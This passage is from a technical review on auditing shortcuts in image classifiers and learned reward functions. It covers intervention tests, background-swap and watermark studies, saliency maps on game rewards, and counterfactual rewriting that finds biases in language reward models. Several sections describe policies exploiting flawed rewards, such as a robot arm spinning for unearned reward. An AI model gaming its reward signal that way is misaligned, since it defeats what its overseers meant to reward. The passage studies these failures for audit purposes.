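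Ravuru and Srivastava think the sentiment result is correct. Retraining the classifier to ignore those patterns did not improve it, which is consistent with their view. But they had not planted a shortcut, so they cannot rule out having missed one. They also ran the first step on preference data from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found patterns correlated with the preference labels. These patterns are only candidate shortcuts, because the experiment did not test whether any reward model uses them.

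The planted design can be adapted to reward models with small changes, and researchers have already injected known biases into them. An experimenter could train one reward model on pairs where a phrase has been added to some of the preferred responses, and a second on the same pairs without the phrase. In place of the spurious score, the experimenter would add the phrase to the lower-reward response in new pairs and count how often that response then gets the higher reward. A method would pass only if it identified the phrase as a shortcut in the first reward model and not in the second.

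## Confirming a suspected shortcut by intervention

Heatmaps, clusters and automated searches identify suspected shortcuts. To find out whether a model uses a suspected feature, researchers intervene by changing the feature, keeping everything else as constant as they can, and measuring how the output changes. The table lists five such tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a positive result rules out | What remains possible |
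|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from an image | The explanation was a false alarm and the model ignores the feature | The edit damaged the image or removed something else |
| Add it to images of another class | General damage, which should not favour one particular class | The chosen images are unusual |
| Swap it across a whole test set | A lucky choice of images | The sensitivity has some cause other than the training data |
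| Retrain without it | A cause unrelated to the training data | The original model differs from the retrained one in other ways |
| Edit it out of the model's activations | Side effects of editing pixels | The edit also removed other features stored in the same direction |

### Removing the feature and adding it elsewhere

The horse tag passed the first two tests. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse when the tag was removed, and it labelled a car as a horse when the tag was pasted in. The second result is better evidence, because damaging a picture may well lower the score of the right answer but should not raise the score of "horse" in particular. Adebayo and colleagues used a spurious score, which expresses the second test as a rate over many pictures.

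Removal can also miss a real shortcut if other cues, like the duplicate tags in the earlier worked example, point to the same answer. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes a network trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Randomizing one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven still supported the same answer. A search that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while one that measured how far the score moved found all eight. A reward model already outputs a score, but auditors of classifiers should therefore record scores as well as decisions.

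### Swapping the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures

Editing a whole test set shows how much a feature matters on average. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this for backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. They then used software to cut out the objects, and recombined objects and backgrounds in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. Random guessing would score 11.1%.

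| Test pictures | Trained on ordinary pictures, large set | Trained on ordinary pictures, small set | Trained on random backgrounds, small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% | 48.8% | 71.1% |
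| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background, with the object's shape blacked out | 55.8% | 42.2% | 26.7% |
| Background, with a black rectangle over the object | 34.0% | 32.9% | 15.3% |
| Background, with more background pasted over the object | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

The networks trained on ordinary pictures could often name the class with no object in view. To measure how much a background misleads a network when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues compared accuracy on objects placed on backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects placed on random backgrounds. The network trained on the large set was 14.3 percentage points less accurate on the random backgrounds. The rough edges of the cut-outs cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of picture have them.

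This control greatly changes the result for another ResNet-50, trained on all of ImageNet. That network scored 96.2% on unaltered pictures and 76.3% on random backgrounds, a loss of 19.9 points. It lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background came from the right class, and only the other 6.0 when the background came from the wrong one. Most of its loss therefore came from the cutting and pasting, or from losing the particular background that suited each object. Without the control, it would seem about as dependent on backgrounds as the network in the first column, which lost 20.7 points.

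Averages can also hide the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, some background made a network answer with the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background did this to 52% of the non-insect objects. Training a policy against a reward model is in effect a search for such cases, so a feature's average effect may understate how much the policy can gain from it.

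### Adding a watermark to every test picture

The carton watermark shows why it matters which category predictions move towards, as well as how much accuracy falls. In the test by Li and colleagues, the watermark lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by about 27 points but raised the average probability of "carton" by only 7.6 points, from almost zero. The watermark clearly pulled pictures towards "carton", but some of the lost accuracy probably has other causes. The watermark's characters cover the middle of the picture, and Bykov and colleagues found that they also raise the scores of other categories.

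The difference is clearer for CLIP, whose overall accuracy fell by 3.6 to 4.9 points, depending on the version, while the average probability of "carton" rose by at most 0.03 points. Wrong predictions of "carton" therefore explain almost none of the loss. CLIP's higher accuracy on watermarked cartons is better evidence that it uses the shortcut, because a watermark that only damaged the picture should make the carton harder to recognise. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so the smallest of these gains, 12 points, amounts to six cartons.

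Nearly every model that Li and colleagues tested, including large models trained on billions of web images, recognised cartons better when the watermark was present. Because the models shared this shortcut, looking for disagreements between them would not have exposed it.

### Retraining without the feature

If a model relies on a feature because the feature predicted the label in training, breaking that link and retraining should remove the reliance. The experiment with pneumonia rates at two hospitals tested this. So did Xiao and colleagues when they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds (last column of the table above). The network scored about 71% whether the background came from the object's own class, a random class or a fixed wrong one.

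It also scored 12.7 points lower on unaltered pictures than the network trained on the same number of ordinary ones. Some of this gap comes from giving up a useful cue, and some may come from training on crude cut-outs. A fall in accuracy on unaltered pictures is therefore hard to interpret, because removing a shortcut and simply making the network worse would both cause it.

Anders and colleagues dealt with this problem in their method, class artifact compensation. One version adds the suspected artifact to training pictures of every class, so that the artifact no longer predicts any class, and then continues training the network. As a control, they trained a second copy of the network for just as long on unaltered pictures. They then tested both copies on validation pictures with and without the artifact.

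For the Chinese characters on cartons and the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, the treated network did much better than the control on pictures with the artifact, and the two did about equally well on pictures without it. When every picture had the jigsaw pattern, the control's accuracy collapsed, while the treated network still classified about half of the pictures correctly.

### Suppressing one shortcut can expose another

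Retraining a network can remove its reliance on one shortcut but make another more harmful. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a set of composite images that a network must classify as showing city cars, such as sedans, or country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points of accuracy a network loses when these cues don't match the type of car.

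| Training method | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, given background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, given object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, given both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives extra weight to the groups of pictures on which the network does worst. When it had labels for only one cue, the loss from the other more than doubled. Li and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole game. Their method, the last-layer ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of edited picture and combines the layers according to which edit seems to be present. It did better on both cues, but it requires someone to list the shortcuts in advance.

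The effect was smaller on ImageNet. When the model trained on pictures repainted in other styles to reduce its reliance on texture, adding the watermark raised carton accuracy by 36 points rather than 30, a difference of three pictures.

Li and colleagues describe the effect as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut, but *Peel, Don't Whack* shows that the same pattern can appear when that reliance has not changed. Suppose a network adds up its evidence with weights of 1 for the car's shape, 2 for the background and 2 for the object. If only the object points to the wrong answer, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the network is right. If training then removes the background's weight, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the network is wrong. The object's weight is still 2, but the background no longer cancels it out.

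With both cues wrong, the total improves from −3 to −1. The theory therefore predicts that removing a shortcut can hurt some groups of pictures but never the worst one. The results on UrbanCars fit this prediction, because all four methods that used labels for a single cue reduced the loss when both cues were wrong. This does not prove that the networks' reliance on the object stayed the same, because accuracy alone does not distinguish a larger weight on the object from the removal of a helpful background.

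Fixing one shortcut changes the results for the others, so an auditor needs to repeat the earlier tests. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts. They do not show that the features it now uses are the right ones.

### Editing the feature out of the activations

The other version of class artifact compensation changes the model and leaves the pictures alone. Anders and colleagues find the artifact's direction, v, as in TCAV and scale it to length 1. They then insert a step into the network that replaces a picture's activations a with

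h(a) = a − v(vᵀa − vᵀz)

where z is the average activation of pictures without the artifact. The step sets the amount of v to its usual value in clean pictures and leaves every direction at right angles to v unchanged. For example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (5, 5), so that vᵀa = 7. If the clean average along v is 2, the step subtracts 5v = (3, 4) and leaves (2, 1).

They applied this to a skin-lesion classifier whose training data contained coloured band-aids next to harmless moles but not next to other lesions. When they added the band-aid direction to the activations at a late layer, the average probability of "mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94, and that of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11. After they inserted the extra step, both probabilities returned to nearly their original values.

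The recovery is weak evidence because it came from removing the same vector that the researchers had just added. Removing the vector also worked fairly well at the input layer, where the vector was not meaningful. Adding it there lowered the probabilities of both "mole" and the correct class, as expected from an edit that merely confuses the network. The change at the late layer is more informative because the probability of "mole" rose while that of the correct class fell.

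Anders and colleagues checked whether the direction represented band-aids by making heatmaps of what activated it. The heatmaps highlighted the band-aids precisely at the late layer, but partly covered the mole at an earlier one. In a separate test on coloured digits, removing a random direction made the network much worse, while removing the learned one made it more accurate on coloured digits. Together these checks are reasonable evidence that the direction represented band-aids, but pasting band-aids into photographs of other lesions would be a more independent test.

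Deleting whole neurons is cruder but can also work. Bykov and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet-trained network by their sensitivity to Chinese characters, then left out the most sensitive ones when training a new classifier for other categories on that layer. Leaving out the top 0.5% greatly reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to the characters, and leaving out as many as 10% did not significantly change its accuracy.

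### When the edit makes the input unnatural

A network has probably never seen a photograph with a grey square in the middle, so if its score falls, the strangeness of the picture may be the cause. The usual remedy is to make a second edit that is equally strange but leaves the suspected feature alone, such as covering an irrelevant region of the same size. If a picture scores 10, covering the tag lowers the score to 4, and covering an equal area elsewhere lowers it to 9, then about 5 of the 6 points lost are due to the tag. One control region could happen to contain something important, so it is better to use many, as in the COVID-19 study that swapped 1,000 random patches.

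The control has to match the kind of edit as well as its size. One method in *Peel, Don't Whack* proposes shortcuts and tests each by editing it in the image. It first compared these edits with mild changes such as flips, crops and colour shifts, and wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. When it used placebos as the comparison instead, it confirmed no placebos and still confirmed all the shortcuts from its first round. The change came after the failure was known, but the lesson is plausible because replacing a background disturbs a picture far more than a crop does.

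Researchers can also vary the background fill. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white and on random noise that, like natural photographs, varies more at large scales than in fine detail. If a result holds on all three backgrounds, it cannot be due to the network reacting specifically to black areas.

Realistic fillings can restore what was removed. Xiao and colleagues avoided software that fills gaps with generated content because it might have learned, for example, that an insect belongs on a flower, and put one back. With their plain fillings, a network trained on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, twice the rate expected from guessing, apparently because the size of the covered area revealed the size of the object.

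### When the edit removes too much or too little

An edit can look natural and still change more than the suspected feature. Anders and colleagues tried to remove the influence of shirt collars on a network that classified faces as male or female, since collars were common in the male pictures and rare in the female ones. The direction they found for collars also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared with collars. In another case, every stole picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so comparing examples could not separate the corners from the garment. At one layer, the edit meant to suppress the corners mainly reduced the relevance of the stole.

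The researchers would need pictures of collars without visible ears, or of different stoles with rounded corners, rather than more pictures of the same kind. They may have to make these pictures themselves. Counterfactual pairs provide such examples, but they are harder to make in text because changing a sentence's tone can easily change its meaning too.

Automatic edits can fail to change the background as intended or can damage the object, and automatic checks can miss both errors. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, an editing model rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background to the other type. An unchanged classifier score after such edits would have given little evidence about whether the classifier used backgrounds. A different editor painted over the objects, and CLIP, used as the checker, accepted 79% to 92% of the results.

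Faulty edits are especially harmful in retraining. In one experiment, edits meant to change only the background of bird pictures also replaced the bird with one of the other class in 5% of cases, while the label stayed the same. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of pictures fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Manually inspecting a random sample of the edits would catch many such errors.

### Who decides whether a feature is legitimate

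An intervention measures how much a feature affects the output, but not whether it should. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred. Using water to recognise a distant boat may be sensible, but it is a fault in a classifier that has to find boats on trailers. Bykov and colleagues consider it reasonable for text to raise the scores of "web site" and "book jacket" but not of "broom", even though the measurement is the same in each case.

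Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious signal as one that predicts the label but has no meaningful connection to how the data arise, and they let experts in the field decide which signals qualify. A radiologist, for example, can say that a hospital tag has no bearing on a child's bone age. ImageNet has no equivalent experts, so Anders and colleagues had to use their own judgement.

Deciding whether a feature is a shortcut is harder for reward models than for image classifiers, because people disagree about what a good response is and the answer varies with the prompt. Headings, for example, help in a long manual but get in the way in a one-line reply. The people who wrote the raters' instructions can say what they meant to reward, but users may want something else. The decision is easier when an edit raises the reward but neither raters nor users prefer the edited response.

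## Saliency maps on reward functions learned in games

Before language reward models became common, researchers tried explanation methods on video games and simulated robots. The true reward in these settings is a short piece of code, so they could check a learned reward against it. Most of this work used reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The first studies mapped what policies responded to, and later studies examined reward functions.

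### Claims about game-playing policies

Researchers who explained game-playing policies rarely tested their explanations by intervention. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps. Forty of them explained what the policy had learned, and only three had further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind by changing the state of the game instead of blurring or covering pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps often highlight gaps, or tunnels, in the wall, and a popular explanation is that policies learn to aim the ball through them. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. But it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right.

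In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent in the maps as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the policy's reward by different amounts, yet the score stayed about equally prominent. The policy depended on the score, but the maps did not show which changes would hurt its performance. The third explanation was that the policy tracked nearby enemies, but moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how prominent they were.

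The tunnel result undermines the general explanation that people had drawn from the Breakout maps. It does not prove that the maps were wrong, since a policy that responds to gaps only in certain places would produce maps like these. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory and can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps to argue that a strong Pong policy was overfitted to its computer opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues obtained maps for Pong policies that looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. But when they hid the opponent's paddle, the policies played no better than random. The opponent follows the ball, so the heights of its paddle and the ball are more than 99% correlated, and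 the policies had learned to use the paddle as a guide. The maps highlighted the paddle but didn't show how much the policies relied on it. Delfosse and colleagues noticed this reliance in a different kind of policy, a human-readable decision tree. A tree trained without information about the opponent played well whether or not the paddle was visible, so hiding it does not make the game unplayable.

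### A wrong rule in a simple grid

Michaud and colleagues applied the same methods to reward functions. When a policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the cause may be the reward or the policy's training, and examining the reward directly helps to show which. The team trained its reward models on the true rewards for an expert's moves, which is easier than learning from human preferences and rules out mistaken labels.

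In the first game, a player on an 11 × 11 grid had to reach a goal block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 if the player had just covered a goal and 0 otherwise. The learned reward took images of the state before the move (s) and after it (s′) as input. Gradient maps showed that it was sensitive almost entirely to s′. This was odd, because the true reward depends on where the goal is in s and whether the player covers that position in s′.

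Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a simpler rule, which gives a reward of 1 if no goal is visible in s′ and 0 otherwise. The two rules agree on all the training data, because a goal disappears from view only when the player covers it. To find out which one the model had learned, the researchers made transitions by hand that the game would never produce.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Guessed rule | Learned reward |
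|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | About 1 |
| Two goals, player reaches one | 1 | 0 | About 0 |
| Many goals, player reaches one | 1 | 0 | Large negative number |

The first two results confirm the guess, and the third refines it. The model seems to start from about 1 and subtract some amount for each goal in view, which was not evident from the gradient map or the guessed rule.

### The score display in Seaquest

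Michaud and colleagues made occlusion maps for two Atari games by blurring parts of the screen instead of covering them. The ball mattered most in Breakout, while the score display mattered most in Seaquest, a submarine game. Seaquest updates the score in the same frame as the reward, so a model can predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without being able to read them. Breakout updates the score one step after the reward, so a model can't use the change to predict it.

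Four other methods worked poorly in these games:

- integrated gradients
- Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with GradCAM
- DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input
- Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features

Michaud and colleagues give no figures for these methods, so they are reporting their experience, not a measured comparison. In the grid, part of the difficulty may have been that the reward depended on the absence of a goal. A method that divides the reward among the things in the picture can't assign credit to a goal that isn't there.

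### Good policies from wrong rewards

For audits, the most important finding is that these faults did not reliably harm the policies. Michaud and colleagues put goals in both corners of the grid and reused their trained reward model. It now gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Even so, policies trained on it did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one.

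In the Atari games, policies were trained both with the score visible and with it hidden. The reward models had always been trained with the score visible. The table shows the points the policies earned.

| | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
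| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score made the learned Seaquest reward much noisier and left the learned Breakout reward unchanged, as expected from the saliency maps. Yet the policy trained on the learned reward lost a larger share of its points in Breakout (37%) than in Seaquest (24%), even though only the Seaquest reward had become noisier. The policies trained on the true reward also did worse, although hiding the score does not change that reward. The figures have no error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

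The grid's reward model would fail badly in some other games. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal when the player touches it. A player following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true reward of 0. The ordinary grid had no such object, so the policy could not exploit the wrong rule.

### Why a change in reward need not change behaviour

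Some changes to a reward function cannot affect which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. A less obvious one is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

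Here a is the action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Over a game that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms cancel in pairs, and the total return G becomes

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the middle term approaches zero as the game gets longer. The last term depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the two returns then differ by a constant that does not depend on the policy. The ranking of policies by expected return therefore stays the same.

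Klassen (2016), in slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that has to travel right through four positions to a goal worth 100 points. It loses 1 point for each move before reaching the goal. With a seemingly helpful bonus of 3 for every move to the right, a move right gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point per round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in potential, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and no discounting, a move right still gains 2 points but a move back loses 4. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did originally.

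If a reward is shaped with a potential that depends on the background colour, its saliency map will highlight the background even though no policy can gain from it. Conversely, swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may hardly change the map but will change which state the policy is trained to reach.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed removing the shaping from a reward before visualizing it. They train a potential that makes the resulting reward R′ as simple as possible, for example by minimizing the average of |R′|. When they added complicated shaping to a simple reward in a 10 × 10 grid, the method recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations still looked noisy afterwards, so their errors were not just harmless shaping. Jenner and Gleave also warn that shaping can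 make the best policy easier or harder to find, so two rewards that are equivalent in theory can produce different policies in practice.

### Accurate preferences, failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by Tien, He and colleagues (2022) reports the opposite failure, in which policies failed even though the reward models used to train them had passed their tests. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, using the true reward to determine which behaviour was preferred.

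| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Poor policy training cannot explain these results, because in every task the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one. In the reaching task, it gave the failing policy 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

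The failing policy in that task folded the robot's arm and spun it. Gradient maps showed that the arm's speed had only a slight positive effect on the reward, which came from a weak correlation in the training data. But the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in those data. For example, a gradient of 0.1 on a speed that can rise by 100 adds up to 10 points, while a gradient of 2 on a distance that can change by 1 adds at most 2. The maps were correct, but ranking features by gradient would have put speed near the bottom. Tien and colleagues explained the failure by comparing each feature's gradient with the range that the feature covered in the policy's own behaviour.

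Removing irrelevant inputs such as speed greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was relevant to the task. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed difference in position instead of a shorter distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the head.

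Where researchers measure the reward also matters. Tien and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true reward using EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned without noise on the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. An audit confined to the training data would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

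In both this experiment and the grid experiment, the outcome depended on whether the policy could reach states where the wrong rule gave high reward. The robot could reach them by spinning its arm, but the player in the grid could not because it had no way to remove the goals, which is why the results seem to contradict each other.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, found similar errors in rewards learned from images. The preferred robot always handled the larger of two cubes, which in the "pick" task was always red. When they swapped the colours, the reward model's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, as expected if it judged by colour. Training on four tasks together, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the others, raised accuracy after the swap to 53.3%. Adding a stated reason ("the cube is larger")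 to each comparison raised it to 96.0%. A script generated these reasons, so reasons written by people may help less.

### Explaining a reward by comparing trajectories

Hand-made transitions take time to construct and may be impossible in the real game. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) automated the comparison in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*. Their method takes a stretch of play and searches for a different series of actions from the same starting state, then shows both versions with their average rewards. The search favours short, similar pairs with very different rewards, and alternatives that a policy trained on the reward would be likely to choose.

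The test used a reward learned from demonstrations in a small game about rescuing people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-chosen features, and then predicted the rewards of new stretches of play. It predicted rewards much better after training on pairs from the best search method than on randomly generated pairs, but the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60. Wehner and colleagues tested one reward function in one game without human readers, so it remains unclear whether people would learn as much from the pairs.

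### What changed with language models

Potential shaping is much less of a problem for language reward models, because they usually score whole responses. The starting state is the prompt, so with the final potential set to zero, shaping can only add a constant for each prompt, which cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Pairs of responses are also easy to obtain, because a second response can be sampled without the search that Wehner and colleagues needed.

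Other differences make audits harder. No code defines the true reward for an essay, so an auditor needs a human judgement to fill in the "true reward" column of the grid table. A language policy can also write any text, so it is more likely than the player in the grid to be able to reach the cases where following a wrong rule earns reward.

Some researchers now attribute the reward to parts of the network instead of parts of the input. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this for two language reward models. In one of them, a block in the final layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 response pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. This shows where the model computes the reward, but not which attribute of the text it rewards.

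The second use is in training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate how much the reward would change if a neutral token replaced each token in a response:

influence of token i ≈ (eᵢ − e₀) · ∂R/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the token's vector and e₀ is the neutral token's vector. The estimates then serve as separate rewards for the tokens, so an attribution error becomes part of what the policy learns to maximise. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did 11.5% better on a mathematics competition than one trained on the outcome alone.

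## Rewriting responses to find what language reward models favour

Pasting a tag into a photograph shows how much the tag affects an image classifier's output. Similarly, researchers can test a language reward model by rewriting a response to change one attribute, such as its tone, and comparing the rewards of the two versions, called a counterfactual pair. An audit may need hundreds of pairs for each attribute, so researchers usually have another language model write them. This method requires access only to the reward model's inputs and outputs. Its weakness is that the rewriter may change more than the intended attribute, just as image editors sometimes damaged the object along with the background.

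### Fixed lists of attributes

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses along 15 attributes, including harmlessness, correctness, assertiveness and verbosity. GPT-4o first picked out the words relevant to the attribute, then edited around those words so that the rest of the response stayed close to the original. It made the higher-reward response worse and the lower-reward response better. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which such a rewrite reverses the reward model's preference.

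Suppose a student asks for advice about an exam, and the two responses have rewards of 3 and 1. A vaguer version of the better response gets 1.5, which preserves the preference, while a version that encourages cheating gets 0, which flips it. If the other response had a reward of 2, the vaguer version would flip the preference too, so the flip rate depends partly on the original gap between the two rewards. The flip rate also doesn't distinguish between a rewrite that lowers the reward from 3 to 1.5 and one that unexpectedly raises it to 4, a limitation that Jiang and colleagues acknowledge.

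Flips are also rarer in long responses. The method found a flip in both directions for 80% of comparisons on a dataset of short, helpful replies, but for only 33% on a dataset whose responses were about 800 words long. The later studies avoid these problems by recording the change in reward.

One result suggests that the flip rates reflect real differences between the reward models. Only one of the three small reward models that Jiang and colleagues compared had trained on harmlessness data. On that kind of data, its preferences flipped most often when GPT-4o changed a response's harmlessness, sensitivity or neutrality, or whether the response avoided answering.

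The rewrites also exposed faults in the same model. For a question about betting on dog fights, it correctly gave the higher reward to a response that declined to help. But the reward rose further when GPT-4o made that response disrespectful to the user or added incorrect information. Two larger, 8-billion-parameter models also rewarded disrespectful rewrites.

Two models can agree on a comparison for different reasons. In one example, two reward models both gave the higher reward to a response that withheld someone's private phone number. One model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made the response less appropriate, less assertive or less relevant. The other model was trained on harmlessness data, and its preference flipped only when GPT-4o changed the response's sensitivity or informativeness, which suggests that it depended more on privacy. Both models would get the same accuracy score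 on this comparison.

### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to tidy up a text while they edit it, so a change in reward may come from the tidying. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice. The first rewrite, y′, switches the attribute, and the second, y″, switches it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original's reward:

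effect = R(y″) − R(y′), if the original has the attribute

effect = R(y′) − R(y″), if the original lacks it

Both texts have been through the rewriter, so a habit that it applies in both directions cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. When GPT-4o changed the first word, it also corrected the typos, although its instructions were to change nothing else. The table gives the rewards for two of their reviews and each method's estimate of the effect of "starts with a vowel".

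| | Vowel, with typos | Consonant, no typos | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 | |
| First rewrite | −5.6 | −5.2 | |
| Second rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 | |
| Effect from one rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −1.0 |
| Effect from two rewrites | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

Comparing the two originals directly gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, nearly all of it due to the typos. A single rewrite still gives −1.0, while the double rewrite gives almost zero. On the full dataset, the first two estimates also moved further from zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

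They prove that the double rewrite is correct on average under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on which way it changes the attribute, and they must add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first condition can easily fail. Suppose the rewriter adds two useful facts whenever it lengthens a response, but removes only filler when it shortens one. If the original response was long, y″ would contain two facts that y′ lacks, and the method would attribute the reward for those facts to length.

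Reber and colleagues used the double rewrite to measure the effect of length, the best-known bias of reward models, in several high-scoring models. They found much smaller effects than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggests, and concluded that the supposed length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. One of these models was built to correct several biases in another, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, it had improved less than it seemed to, and may have started to penalise complexity. These results concern particular models and one rewriter's way of lengthening responses, so they don't rule out a strong preference for length in other reward models.

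Adding an attribute can change the reward by a different amount than removing it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two effects separately as well as together. The effect of adding is usually more relevant to an audit, because a policy in training will add whatever raises its reward.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

The double rewrite makes a measurement more reliable, but someone still has to choose what to measure. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated this step too. They looked for attributes that the reward model favours and that a capable LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. For an attribute A, they define two quantities over many counterfactual pairs:

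R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half

R(A) is the bias strength. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The second condition is meant to exclude attributes that improve a response, such as a correct answer.

The target was Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model that was then first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate user prompts for each. The search then ran separately on each topic:

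1. Six language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores, and lists features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions do not mention reward model biases, because it might otherwise just list the well-known ones.
3. After merging similar suggestions, the search keeps 64 candidates.
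4. A rewriter adds each candidate attribute to a sample of answers. The search calculates R(A) and J(A), and keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 4.

With four rounds of variations, each topic has 64 + 4 × 16 × 4 = 320 candidates, and the last round keeps ten.

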